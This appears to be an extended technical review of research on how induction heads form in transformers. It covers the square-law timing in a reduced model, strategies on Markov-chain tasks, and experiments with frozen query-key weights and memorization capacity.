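Blocks that connect content with position codes are zero, because one can flip the sign of all position codes and leave the content alone, which forces G = −G. Blocks that compare position codes with each other can also contain a multiple of the swap, because only rotations compatible with the swapped halves are allowed.

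Three numbers remain in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output matrix. Weights that start at zero have this form, and every gradient step preserves it, so they keep it throughout training. The proof covers gradient descent with finite steps and doesn't assume gradient flow. In experiments with random batches of 512 prompts, the trained weights showed the predicted pattern.

### What the three numbers do

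Three of the 19 numbers form the induction head:

- α, in the first layer, makes each label attend to its own item by matching their position codes. In the example, the label 5 receives a copy of "owl".
- β, in the second layer, makes the query attend to positions whose copied item matches it. The final "owl" finds the 5.
- γ, in the output matrix, passes on the content of the position that the query attended to.

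The circuit needs two layers because the 5 and the final "owl" have nothing in common until the first layer has copied something.

Muşat and colleagues found these three numbers by training the model and watching all 19. As the loss dropped, α, β and γ grew larger than the others. When they held the other 16 at zero, the loss followed almost the same curve and dropped slightly earlier. The symmetry argument proves that the model reduces to 19 numbers, but not that these three suffice. The evidence for that is experimental and comes from prompts of 8 to 32 pairs.

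### Why the wait grows with the square of the context length

To derive the timing, Muşat and colleagues train only α, β and γ. They also assume that training follows gradient flow, that all items, labels and codes are orthogonal unit vectors, that no position can attend to itself, and that the query always refers to the last pair.

The model then reduces to two attention weights. The last label attends to its item with weight

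w = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

and the query attends to that label with weight

p = e^(βw) / (e^(βw) + 2N − 1)

The loss is (1 − γp)² + γ²(1 − p)²/(2N − 1). The first term measures how much of the correct label is missing from the output, and the second measures how much of everything else is mixed in.

At the start, all attention is uniform. The average that reaches the output contains the right label with weight 1/(2N), so γ grows at a rate of about 1/N. During this stage, the model learns to output a weak blend of the whole prompt.

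β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N² because its effect is diluted twice, each time by a factor of about 1/(2N). The first layer is still untrained, so it copies only about 1/(2N) of the last label's item to that label, and raising β barely changes the query's score for the label. A change in the score then changes the attention weight by only about 1/(2N) as much. α can't grow until β is positive, because what the first layer copies makes no difference if the second layer doesn't use it.

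Muşat and colleagues define the induction head as formed once α, β and γ all exceed 1/2. They prove that γ reaches 1/2 first, then β, then α. Up to constant factors, the time to reach 1/2 is proportional to N for γ and to N² for β and α.

The constants follow from the paper's equations, although the paper does not include this calculation. When γ is close to 1 and the prompt is long, β grows at the rate e^α/(2N²) and α stays close to β²/2, so as each grows, the other grows faster.

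| Event | Approximate time, long prompts | Approximate time, N = 32 | Loss, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ reaches 1/2 | 0.7N | 22 | 0.988 |
| β reaches 1/2 | N² | 1,000 | 0.984 |
| α reaches 1/2 | 1.7N² | 1,800 | 0.984 |
| The loss falls to one half | 2.5N² | 2,500 | 0.5 |

When all three numbers have passed 1/2, the query still gives the right label only 1.6% of its attention, hardly more than at the start, and the loss has barely changed. The definition therefore marks a point about 70% of the way through the plateau, before the model can do the task. The square law still holds, because the time until the loss actually drops is also proportional to N².

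This plateau occurs because attention is spread thinly over a long prompt, and all weights start at exactly zero. The plateaus in linear attention came instead from small starting weights, and the approximate formula for their duration didn't include the context length.

### How far the experiments go

Muşat and colleagues confirmed the N² law in simulations, but only in the model with three trainable numbers, orthogonal inputs and a query that always refers to the last pair. These simulations check the derivation, but they don't test whether the law would hold if the other 16 numbers were also trained or if the query could refer to any pair.

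Which pair the query refers to could matter. If it refers to the last pair, the right label is the only position before the query that can fetch the queried item. If it refers to an earlier pair, every later position also fetches a little of that item while attention is uniform, and the right label competes with all of them.

They also trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices and layer outputs added together in the usual way. It started from random weights and trained for 300 steps with AdamW on prompts containing eight pairs of tokens. After training, each position in the first layer attended to the one before it, the second layer matched the query with the tokens that the first layer had fetched, and the output matrix returned the token that the second layer had found.

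The experiment supports the description of the finished circuit, but it did not test the order of growth or the formation time. The model was also very wide, with 2,048 directions, while its vocabulary and position codes need about 256 to keep all the fetched information apart. In a narrower model these pieces might overlap, and describing the stream as holding them side by side would be less accurate.

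### An earlier proof with staged training

The proof by Nichani and colleagues shows what is needed to avoid some of these assumptions. In their task, most tokens depend on one earlier token, called the parent. The parent's position is the same in all prompts, but the probabilities that link parent and child are new in each one. Lists of items and labels fit this description, as do Markov chains. When trained on Markov chains, the model becomes an induction head that counts transitions.

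They first trained a two-layer model with a side-by-side stream, and only three blocks of weights became large. These blocks have the same roles as α, β and γ. For the proof, they fixed the output matrix by hand, set all other blocks to zero and trained the two attention blocks one after the other.

In the first stage, training changes only the first layer. Nichani and colleagues show that this layer's gradient tracks mutual information, which measures how much information one token carries about another. A token's parent carries more information about it than any other earlier token, because information can only be lost over further steps. Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest. In the second stage, training changes only the second layer, and a symmetry between the possible tokens leaves a single number to train. The final loss approaches the best possible value as sequences get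 longer.

The staging matters because the gradient of the first layer is proportional to the strength of the second. Nichani and colleagues give the second layer a small positive strength and keep it fixed while the first layer trains. In the three-number model, this strength is β, which has to grow from zero and stays larger than α. The staged schedule therefore imposes the order of learning and does not show how long ordinary training would take.

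The proofs by Nichani and colleagues and by Muşat and colleagues each assume part of what the other derives. The first layer in Nichani and colleagues' model has to learn which of many positions to attend to, whereas the swapped position codes in Muşat and colleagues' model reduce that search to one number.

### Fuller models on similar tasks

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured formation times on nearly the same task with a much less simplified model. Their two-layer transformer had feed-forward layers and layer normalization and trained with Adam. The time until it answered 5% of queries correctly followed

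time ∝ V^0.79 · N^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens. The exponent for N is close to 2, which is good evidence that the square law doesn't depend on the simplifications. Zucchet and colleagues suspect a similar cause, namely that the model has to learn two narrow attention patterns together. In a simpler task of theirs that requires only one such pattern, their theory predicts that the wait grows roughly in proportion to the context length.

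A larger vocabulary delays formation in their transformer, but the three-number model has no counterpart to vocabulary size. They also found that both attention layers learned at the same time. This is compatible with the three-number model, even though β passes a threshold before α does. By the calculation above, the attention patterns of both layers sharpen together in the short period just before the loss falls.

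Muşat and colleagues suggest that repeated items could help an induction head form faster by making the context effectively shorter. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by including the queried item several times in the prompt, and the induction head formed up to four times faster. But too much repetition encouraged shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent label.

How suddenly the circuit appears may depend on softmax. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied only the first layer's copying step and varied the amount of training data instead of the training time. With softmax, attention jumped to the previous token at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, the model first attended to all tokens equally and then shifted gradually towards the previous one. Lavie and colleagues also point out that timescales proportional to the context length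 and its square can't by themselves show whether a change is a true jump or fast but smooth.

### Formation times in language models

Induction heads form abruptly in language models too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Olsson and colleagues saw this happen between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. When they built the previous-token step directly into the attention computation, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The three-number model predicts a change in this direction, since with a working first layer β would grow at a rate proportional to 1/N instead of 1/N².

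Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested the context-length law most directly, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the context length and batch size. They also analysed checkpoints of six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. They then measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. The formation point is where this score begins its sharp rise. Across 35 models, the number of weight updates before that point was roughly

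U = 570,000 / (B^0.37 · N^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per update and N now counts tokens. On models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of U. Aoyama and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. That figure is somewhat flattering, because the number of tokens is U·B·N, so both sides of the comparison contain B and N.

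Formation times in language models thus follow a power law, but they decrease with context length, whereas the square law has them increase. With 16 sequences per update, the formula gives roughly 16,000 updates at a context of 64 tokens and fewer than 3,000 at 1,024. The square law would instead multiply the number of updates by 256. Measured in training tokens, formation does take longer with longer contexts, but only by a factor of about three in this example.

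Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to three effects of a longer context. Each update contains more tokens, natural text contains more repeated word pairs, and the right earlier token becomes harder to find. The theory of Muşat and colleagues includes only the last effect. Its prompts contain one prediction and one relevant pair regardless of length, and the population loss already averages over unlimited data, so more tokens per update could not improve the gradient.

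More tokens per update can't be the whole explanation. If the context doubles while the batch size halves, the number of tokens per update stays the same, yet the fitted formula still predicts 16% fewer updates. Repeated word pairs may not account for the rest. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of text chunks with repeated pairs at a fixed context length, the heads became stronger and formed more steeply, with no significant change in when they began to form.

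Some repetition is still necessary for induction heads to form. In artificial text, they never formed when a recurring token had only a 10% chance of being followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, they formed at a 30% chance but not at 20%. In natural text, no heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The task of Muşat and colleagues has no such threshold, because looking up the earlier pair always gives the right answer.

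Model size, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the formation point. This resembles the theory, in which the same 19 numbers describe training at any width D, but it may be a coincidence, since the language models also differed in depth and number of heads. All the models above 350 million weights were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length.

In the three-number model, β grows for most of the plateau while the loss hardly changes. This hidden build-up may also have a counterpart in the results of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traced which training examples contributed to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, not concentrated in the period of rapid change. The heads continued to develop even when 95% of the examples in that period were masked.

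The square law might still matter at longer contexts. In runs with 128 sequences per update and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the head again formed later at the longest contexts. They suspect that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while the search keeps getting harder, but they have not shown that this caused the delay or that it occurs in other settings.

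## A reduced model and a full transformer on the same Markov chains

When a law derived from the three-number model fails in a language model, the cause could be the architecture, the optimizer or the text, because all three changed. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) made a closer comparison in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They worked out what a full transformer does on sequences from Markov chains, removed parts until they could calculate how it learns, and then put some of the parts back. Their reduced model explains why the transformer suddenly starts to use pairs of neighbouring states. But its law for when this happens fails under the settings they had used to train the full transformer.

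### Four ways to predict the next state

Each chain has 10 states and a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. Before training, Gibson and colleagues drew K of these tables at random, so K corresponds to the number of tasks T in regression. Every training sequence comes from one of the K chains, and the model must predict each next state. Their full transformer has two layers with one attention head each, a width of 64, feed-forward layers, layer normalization and rotary position codes. They trained it with AdamW on sequences of 256 states.

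The task comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which also identifies four strategies for solving it. A model can memorize the training chains and work out which one produced the sequence, or it can generalize by estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. In both cases, it can use counts of single states or of neighbouring pairs.

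For example, suppose a task has only two states, the sequence is A B A B A A B A, and the training set contained two chains. The first moves from A to B with probability 0.9 and back with the same probability, so it spends half its time in each state. The second moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.3, so it spends 60% of its time in A.

| Strategy | Evidence in the sequence | Probability that B comes next |
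|---|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | 3 of the 8 states are B | 0.40 |
| Generalize from pairs | B followed A 3 times out of 4 | 0.67 |
| Memorize, using single states | The counts slightly favour the second chain (56% to 44%) | 0.51 |
| Memorize, using pairs | The transitions point to the first chain (99.6%) | 0.90 |

The generalizing strategies add one to each count, which is the best correction when all probability tables are equally likely. If the first chain produced the sequence, the pair memorizer is exactly right after eight states. If a new chain with a probability of 0.6 produced it, the pair memorizer still predicts 0.90, while pair counting would approach 0.6 in a longer sequence.

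Memorizing has a large advantage on the training chains. With 128 chains, the ideal pair memorizer nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states. Pair counting needs about 10,000 states to perform comparably.

### Finding the strategy inside the full transformer

Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on 8 to 1,024 chains and found that the transformers' predictions were nearly always close to one of the four ideal strategies throughout training. Each transformer first generalized from single states. Those trained on few chains then memorized them, at first using single states and later pairs. Those trained on more chains switched to pair counting and began to memorize only after much more training.

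A model can therefore gain the ability to handle new chains and then lose it. Park and colleagues observed this with 128 chains. The error on new chains dropped after about 600 training steps and then rose, while the error on the training chains did not rise.

To detect the use of pairs, Park and colleagues shuffled the sequence, which preserves the single-state counts but destroys the order. Gibson and colleagues looked at the attention weights directly, using three measures:

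- the attention that each position pays to the one before it
- the attention it pays to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, as in an induction head
- the effective number of positions it attends to, calculated from the entropy of the weights

When the model counted pairs, the first measure was high in the first layer and the second was high in the second layer. When the model memorized from pairs, the first layer still attended to the previous state, but the second layer averaged over almost the whole sequence. In both single-state strategies, the first layer averaged this way.

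They then traced the path of the information by dividing the transformer into 23 connections. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the important connections and cut all the others at once. The remaining circuits still reproduced the strategies reasonably well. This worked less well for pair memorizing with 64 or 128 chains, where many more connections were necessary.

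The tracing also showed that the induction head relied on the first feed-forward layer. The second attention layer matched states using the output of that feed-forward layer, not the direct output of the first attention layer. Gibson and colleagues consider the two routes functionally equivalent. Their reduced model depends on this equivalence because it has no feed-forward layer at that point.

### From the full transformer to eight numbers

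The reduction takes five steps:

1. A fixed vector with a single 1 and nine 0s represents each state, replacing the trained embedding.
2. The attention layers place their outputs side by side, as in the three-number model, so the value matrices and the first feed-forward layer become unnecessary. A merged matrix also replaces the key and query matrices.
3. A relative position bias replaces the rotary codes. It is a trained number for each distance, added to the attention score. Rotary codes instead rotate the queries and keys, so position and content affect each other.
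4. A weighted average of four predictions replaces the last feed-forward layer. One prediction repeats the current state, and the others are the averages that reach the output through the first attention layer, the second, or both.
5. Symmetry reduces each remaining matrix to one number. If every sequence comes from a new chain, all states are interchangeable, so a matrix needs only one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. Softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, so only the difference between the two values matters in the attention layers. A similar argument covers the output weights.

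This leaves one number in the first attention layer, four in the second, three independent weights for the average, and the position biases. Gibson and colleagues tested the symmetry argument by training a version in which every entry of the attention matrices was free. Only the diagonal entries in a single block grew, and they grew together.

In practice, two numbers drive the change to pair counting. The position bias δ makes the first layer attend to the previous state, and β sets how strongly the second layer matches the current state with the first layer's output. They have the same roles as α and β in the three-number model.

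### Why the change is sudden

Gibson and colleagues trained the reduced model on sequences of 1,024 states and computed the loss only on the last prediction. The model quickly learned the single-state counts. Its loss then stayed nearly flat for a long time before dropping sharply to the level of pair counting, much like that of the full transformer with many chains.

A rough calculation that replaces all counts with their long-run averages suggests that β and δ are useful only together. The gradient would then be zero at the start, and nothing would push the two numbers up rather than down. A more careful calculation shows that two small biases in the sequences push both up.

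To see the effect of β, suppose that the current state is A and that B often follows A. The untrained first layer stores at each position the average of everything up to that point. At an earlier B, this average contains slightly more A's than usual, because an A probably came just before. Raising β therefore shifts attention towards the B's, which makes B a more likely prediction. The effect at position i is proportional to 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is roughly ln N.

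The bias on δ arises because chains tend to return to the state they were in two steps earlier. With 10 states and random transition tables, this happens with an average probability of 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a typical state is. This pushes δ up through the first layer's direct prediction, although that prediction has no weight in the final solution.

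Near the plateau, the two numbers grow as

dβ/dt ≈ I ln N / (3N),  dδ/dt ≈ 0.08 / (3N)

where I is a constant that depends on how the tables are drawn. Gibson and colleagues prove that I cannot be negative, but the rates themselves rest on approximations, such as treating distant states in a sequence as independent. While both numbers are small, the loss hardly changes. Once they reach about 1, softmax quickly concentrates attention on the matching positions, and the loss falls.

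To test the account, they redrew the second-to-last state of every sequence at random, which removes the bias on δ. According to the theory, β should still grow in proportion to time, while δ should grow with the square of time, because only β now drives δ. Simulations of the reduced model showed both patterns.

### Which settings preserve the timing law

Because β grows at a rate proportional to ln N/N, the wait before the drop should be proportional to N/ln N. If the loss covers every position, as in language models, averaging over the shorter contexts changes this to N/(ln N)². Going from 256 to 1,024 states would multiply the wait by 3.2 in the first case and 2.6 in the second, compared with 16 under the square law of Muşat and colleagues.

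This difference comes from the tasks. In a Markov chain, useful positions occur throughout the sequence, so their effects add up to ln N before division by N. The three-number model has only one useful position, near the end of the prompt, so the sum has just one term, of about 1/N.

Gibson and colleagues checked the law on a fuller model by restoring the trained embeddings, the separate query, key and value matrices, and the final feed-forward layer. They still placed the outputs of the attention layers side by side and left out layer normalization and the first feed-forward layer.

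| Position codes | Optimizer | Loss measured at | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bias | SGD | Last position | Fits N/ln N |
| Relative bias | SGD | Every position | Consistent with N/(ln N)² |
| Relative bias | AdamW | Last position | Still depends on N |
| Relative bias | AdamW | Every position | Roughly constant |
| Rotary | AdamW | Last position or every position | Does not follow the predicted law |

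The four strategies were found in a full transformer that used rotary position embeddings and was trained with AdamW and a loss at every position. The timing law has therefore been confirmed for a reduced model with some of the removed components restored, but not for the full transformer it was meant to explain.

AdamW's effect is easier to understand than that of rotary codes, because AdamW divides its updates by recent gradient size, which cancels a factor such as (ln N)²/N. When the loss is computed only at the last position, sampling noise in the small batches probably prevents complete cancellation. For rotary codes, Gibson and colleagues say only that mixing position and content produces dynamics outside their theory.

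When the restored matrices started with large weights, β still grew roughly in proportion to time, but much faster. When they started with small weights, neither β nor δ followed the simple growth laws.

### A second model for memorizing

The eight-number model cannot memorize chains, because its numbers apply identically to every state and so cannot store a collection of different probability tables. It also assumes a new chain for every sequence, and it lacks the feed-forward layers needed to memorize from pairs.

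Attention alone can store a pair only as the sum of a code for the current state and a code for the previous one. Averaging this sum over a long sequence leaves only the single-state frequencies. The sequences ABABABAB… and AABBAABB… would give the same average, although their transitions differ. The first feed-forward layer solves this by giving each pair its own nonlinear code. The second attention layer averages these codes into one vector, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. The second feed-forward layer then combines this vector with the current state to produce the prediction.

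Moving the task vector between sequences confirmed its role. When a transformer trained on 128 chains processed a sequence from one chain but received the task vector of another, it predicted with the other chain's probabilities. Linear decoders could identify the chain from the vector more reliably than they could recover the pair counts, at least when there were few chains relative to the model's width. So the vector seems to record which chain is present rather than the statistics of the sequence.

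Their second minimal model keeps only this mechanism:

φ = average of F(xᵢ₊₁, xᵢ) over the sequence,  prediction = H(xₙ, φ)

F and H are feed-forward networks, and φ is the task vector. The model receives neighbouring pairs directly and averages them uniformly, so it has no trained attention. Unlike the eight-number model, it has no approximate equations describing its training. It is meant to show which part limits memorizing.

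The minimal model memorized its training chains when K was small. When K was very large and φ had about 100 dimensions, enough to represent all the pair frequencies, it came close to ideal pair counting without an induction head. The full transformer could do the same. When Gibson and colleagues ruled out an induction head by forcing its second layer to attend uniformly, all four strategies still appeared once the width was about 100. Good predictions on new chains therefore do not prove that a model contains an induction head.

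### Two thresholds in the number of chains

Two values of K separate the possible outcomes of training. With fewer than about 94 chains, the full transformer goes directly from single-state counts to memorizing, while with more it forms an induction head first. This threshold comes from measuring whether induction-head attention exceeded 0.45 during training. Park and colleagues found an abrupt change in the same range using sequences twice as long. After 839 steps, the error on new chains dropped sharply once there were more than 64 chains.

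Near 94 chains, the outcome depends on the random starting weights. Some of the 64 runs formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between two circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, and the other then receives a smaller gradient.

To test this, they changed how fast each circuit was learned. Reducing the gradient for previous-state attention in the first layer to a tenth roughly doubled the threshold without changing the architecture. Giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence made memorizing faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Nallamala, 2025) had already proposed that learning speeds, not a limited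 capacity to memorize, control this transition. Reddy is an author of both papers. A lack of capacity could not explain the lower threshold, because transformers well above it do eventually memorize.

Capacity seems to matter at the upper threshold, beyond which the transformer should never return to memorizing. No experiment can observe "never", so Gibson and colleagues estimated the threshold from the time between the appearance of the induction head and the point where memorizing lowered the training loss below that of ideal pair counting. As K increased, this time grew approximately as

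1 / (7,000 − K)²

apart from a linear offset in the fit. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes this part of the wait four times as long. Both the 7,000 and the exponent of 2 are fitted values, and no theory in the paper predicts either of them. A second estimate used the share of chains that the transformer eventually memorized, which fell steadily beyond about 256 chains. Extended in a straight line, it reaches zero at about 5,000. The two estimates agree roughly, but both are extrapolations.

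In the minimal memorizing model, the threshold depended little on the depth of F. It rose roughly exponentially with the dimension of φ for dimensions below 100, and a second hidden layer in H raised it from around 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000. This suggests that turning the task vector into the right probabilities is harder than recognizing the chain. But the full transformer's feed-forward layers have only one hidden layer, and its estimated threshold is still about 7,000. The minimal model may therefore identify the right bottleneck, but it does not predict the full transformer's threshold from the depth of its feed-forward layers.

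Raventós and colleagues defined their threshold in regression by the direction in which further training moved the model, so it is comparable to the upper threshold here. A study that stops training early could easily report the lower threshold instead, so two measurements of the same transition may differ by a large factor.

### Copying and smoothing in the induction head

Later work examined the induction head's two steps more closely. The jump to copying that Lavie and colleagues found concerns the first step, represented by δ. Their theory describes the attention pattern with two numbers, one for uniform averaging and one for copying. With softmax, each pattern has its own minimum in the effective loss, and attention jumps to copying when the copying minimum becomes the deeper of the two. The data needed for the jump grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length. Networks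 trained with Adam closely followed the theory.

This supports the idea that a few numbers and softmax are enough to produce an abrupt change. But Lavie and colleagues trained one layer to output the previous token, so copying was trained directly, while in the eight-number model it has to emerge from predicting the next state. They also conclude that the jump comes without warning, but this applies to finished networks trained on increasing amounts of data. Within a single training run of the eight-number model, β grows during the plateau, as it does in the three-number model, so a researcher tracking β could see the change coming.

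D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, qualify the description of the second step as counting. The eight-number model counts pairs exactly only when δ and β are infinite. It then predicts with the raw proportions, without the added ones, and gives zero probability to any transition that has not yet occurred. With perfect copying but a finite β, the head also pays some attention to positions that don't match. In the example sequence, its probability for B is

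3e^β / (4e^β + 3)

This equals 0.43 at β = 0, where it reflects the single-state frequencies (leaving out the first state, which has no predecessor), and rises towards 0.75 as β grows. At β = 1.8 it is 0.67, which happens to match the best generalizing prediction in the table. A finite β can therefore help by smoothing estimates based on few observations. D'Angelo and colleagues also show that a special token at the start of the sequence can supply the added counts, since the head can give it a fixed amount of attention regardless of the other tokens.

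The experiments used Markov chains with five states in which the next state depends on the previous two. In one experiment, contexts ending in the same state had similar next-state probabilities, so partial matches were informative. A hand-built attention model with only two trained parameters predicted about as well as a standard two-layer transformer with layer normalization and a feed-forward layer. As predicted, the standard transformer put most of its attention on full matches and some on partial ones. This is good evidence that the simplified circuit describes the trained induction head, but the standard transformer used relative position biases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the description also holds with rotary position embeddings.

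## Query and key weights frozen at random values

Gibson and colleagues removed parts of a transformer until they could calculate how the rest learns. Dong and colleagues instead left some of a language model's weights at their random starting values and trained the others to see which abilities the model could still acquire. They did not need to solve the model mathematically, so they could keep a realistic Llama-style architecture with softmax, feed-forward layers and rotary position embeddings.

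### Variants of a Llama-style model

They compared the standard model with three variants:

- In the frozen query-key model, the query and key matrices of every layer keep their random values. All other weights train as usual.
- In the frozen feed-forward model, the feed-forward layers keep their random values, while attention trains.
- In the random mixing model, which they call MixiT, each position receives its own vector plus a random combination of the others, which is the same for every input. MixiT has no queries or keys to rotate, so it uses trained position codes instead.

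| Task | Standard | Frozen query-key | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognizing balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Log perplexity on Wikitext (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
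| Log perplexity on Fineweb-edu (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The retrieval task lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, much like the item-label task of Muşat and colleagues. In k-hop induction, the model has to chain such lookups. It finds an earlier copy of the current token, takes the token that followed it, and repeats the process with that token for up to 16 steps.

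The addition, parentheses and sentiment tasks required neither trained queries and keys nor input-dependent attention. The word vectors of a Yelp review, mixed in fixed proportions, apparently carry enough information to tell praise from complaint, even when the language is complicated. On retrieval and k-hop induction, the frozen query-key model stayed within about three points of the standard model, while random mixing failed. The k-hop test used only 100 sequences, so the three-point gap is less certain than the failure of random mixing.

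The 97% on retrieval also depends on the length of the list. In a comparison of two-layer models, random mixing did poorly once lists could hold 20 pairs, and the frozen query-key model lost accuracy at 40. The standard model and the frozen feed-forward model solved the task at every length tested, so training the queries and keys mattered for long lists.

In language modeling, the frozen query-key model came closer to the standard model than random mixing did, but its deficit looks small when expressed in log perplexity. Its log perplexity on Wikitext was 0.29 higher than the standard model's, so its perplexity was about 34% higher (e^0.29 ≈ 1.34). On Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, its perplexity was about 12% higher. Random mixing increased perplexity by a factor of 2.6 on Wikitext and 2.8 on Fineweb-edu.

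### How frozen matrices can still select

The frozen model can retrieve because its attention still depends on the prompt, through vectors that come from trained layers. With R = KᵀQ, the score of position i against position j is

sᵢⱼ = zᵢᵀ R zⱼ / √d

R stays fixed, but training can move the vectors zᵢ and zⱼ until the right pair gets a high score.

For example, suppose that R has the rows (0.3, −1.1) and (0.8, 0.4), and the current position holds the vector (1, 0). Multiplying this vector by R gives (0.3, 0.8). Ignoring the factor √d, the correct position, with the vector (0.5, −0.5), scores −0.25, and a competing position, with the vector (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.55. The correct position therefore gets only 31% of the attention. If training moves its vector to (0.6, 1.6), its score rises to 1.46 and its share to 71%, although R has not changed. In MixiT, the share would stay the same however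 the vectors changed.

Dong and colleagues found a complete induction head in the frozen query-key model. The drop at 40 pairs may occur because the same vectors must work with every head's random matrices and also carry the information needed for the output.

They also prove that one attention layer with frozen queries and keys, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs. Each head contributes a random attention pattern, and the trained weights combine these patterns. The theorem gives no upper bound on the number of heads needed, and it does not show that training finds the right combination.

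Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT lacks this ability because its mixing is linear in the input, but their argument doesn't account for the model's nonlinear feed-forward layers. In the Markov-chain experiments, a model that used uniform averaging followed by trained feed-forward layers could predict new chains once it was wide enough. A model with random mixing may similarly be able to retrieve from short lists, even though it cannot form an induction head.

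MixiT's attention pattern is both random and independent of the input, so either property could explain its failure. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, separated the two in language models with about 500 million weights. In one variant, trained query and key matrices received the same random vectors for every input, so each layer learned one attention pattern and applied it to every text. This variant performed much worse than the standard model, whose attention depends on the input. Its perplexity on Wikitext was 84.8, compared with 38.1 for the standard model, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 1.3%, compared with 22.9%.

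Another of their variants computed queries and keys from the original token embeddings instead of the vectors at the current layer. Its attention depended on the input, but its perplexity was still 79.9. This is probably because a token's own embedding contains no information about the previous token, which the second step of an induction head needs to find a match. The frozen query-key model keeps this information because each layer receives what earlier layers have added.

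The vectors also adapt to fixed attention matrices in a language model that has already been pretrained. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) pretrained models with 0.6 billion weights, then continued training them on long texts with all attention matrices frozen at their pretrained values. Attention still became more concentrated. In the models with the widest heads, the average score on a long-context benchmark rose by 7.4 points, and training the attention matrices as well added only 2.3 more. The models with the narrowest heads did not improve unless those matrices were also trained.

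### Memorization when capacity is limited

Retrieval depends mainly on attention, while memorization depends more on the feed-forward layers. To measure this, Dong and colleagues trained small two-layer models on 262,144 random associations. Each answer was a number from 1 to 512, so storing it took 9 bits.

| Model | Accuracy | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
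| Frozen query-key | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Random mixing | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen feed-forward | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

The first version of the paper, titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, attributes the 1.13 bits to the frozen query-key model in its text but to the frozen feed-forward model in its table. The table is right, since 262,144 × 9 bits × 19% accuracy ÷ 394,880 gives 1.13.

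Freezing the feed-forward layers halves the number of trainable weights, which lowers accuracy by itself. But on average, the remaining trainable weights also each stored more than 60% less information about the answers.

Freezing the query and key weights, which make up 8% of the trainable weights, also lowered accuracy by 31 points. Random mixing did almost as well as the frozen query-key model, so input-dependent attention helped little here without trained queries and keys. The standard model's 2.98 bits is only a lower bound, because the model had already learned every association and the task could not show whether it could learn more.

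Training the query and key weights helps memorization when capacity is scarce, as it is in the small models. With larger models, the standard, frozen query-key and random mixing versions all memorized 100% of the associations, so a researcher who tested only large models would miss this benefit.

### Freezing layers for the first 300 steps

In an earlier experiment, *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) formed an induction head in a two-layer model in nearly the opposite way. They left the embeddings, the position codes and most value and output matrices at random values. They set the query matrices to the identity and trained the key matrices, so each key matrix served as the combined query-key matrix.

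The sequences imitated the letter pairs in Shakespeare's text, except that in each sequence, certain trigger letters always came before particular letters chosen for that sequence alone. A model could predict these chosen letters only from an earlier occurrence in the same sequence. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted them with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

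To find out which weights had to learn first, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer from the simplified model and measured the loss only on the letters that could be predicted this way. Three matrices remained to be trained, namely the key matrix of each layer and the output matrix of the second layer. They froze some of these until step 300 and then released them:

- With both key matrices frozen, the output matrix learned the right associations, though accuracy stayed low.
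- With the output matrix frozen, the key matrices learned nothing.
- The second layer's key matrix learned more easily while the first layer's was frozen than the other way round, but training them together seemed to help both.

As in the three-number model, the output matrix initially receives an average of the whole context. After a trigger letter has occurred once, this average contains slightly more of the right answer than it would in other sequences, which is enough for the output matrix to learn which vector stands for which letter. Until then, attending more to the right position does not improve the prediction, and the key matrices get no useful gradient.

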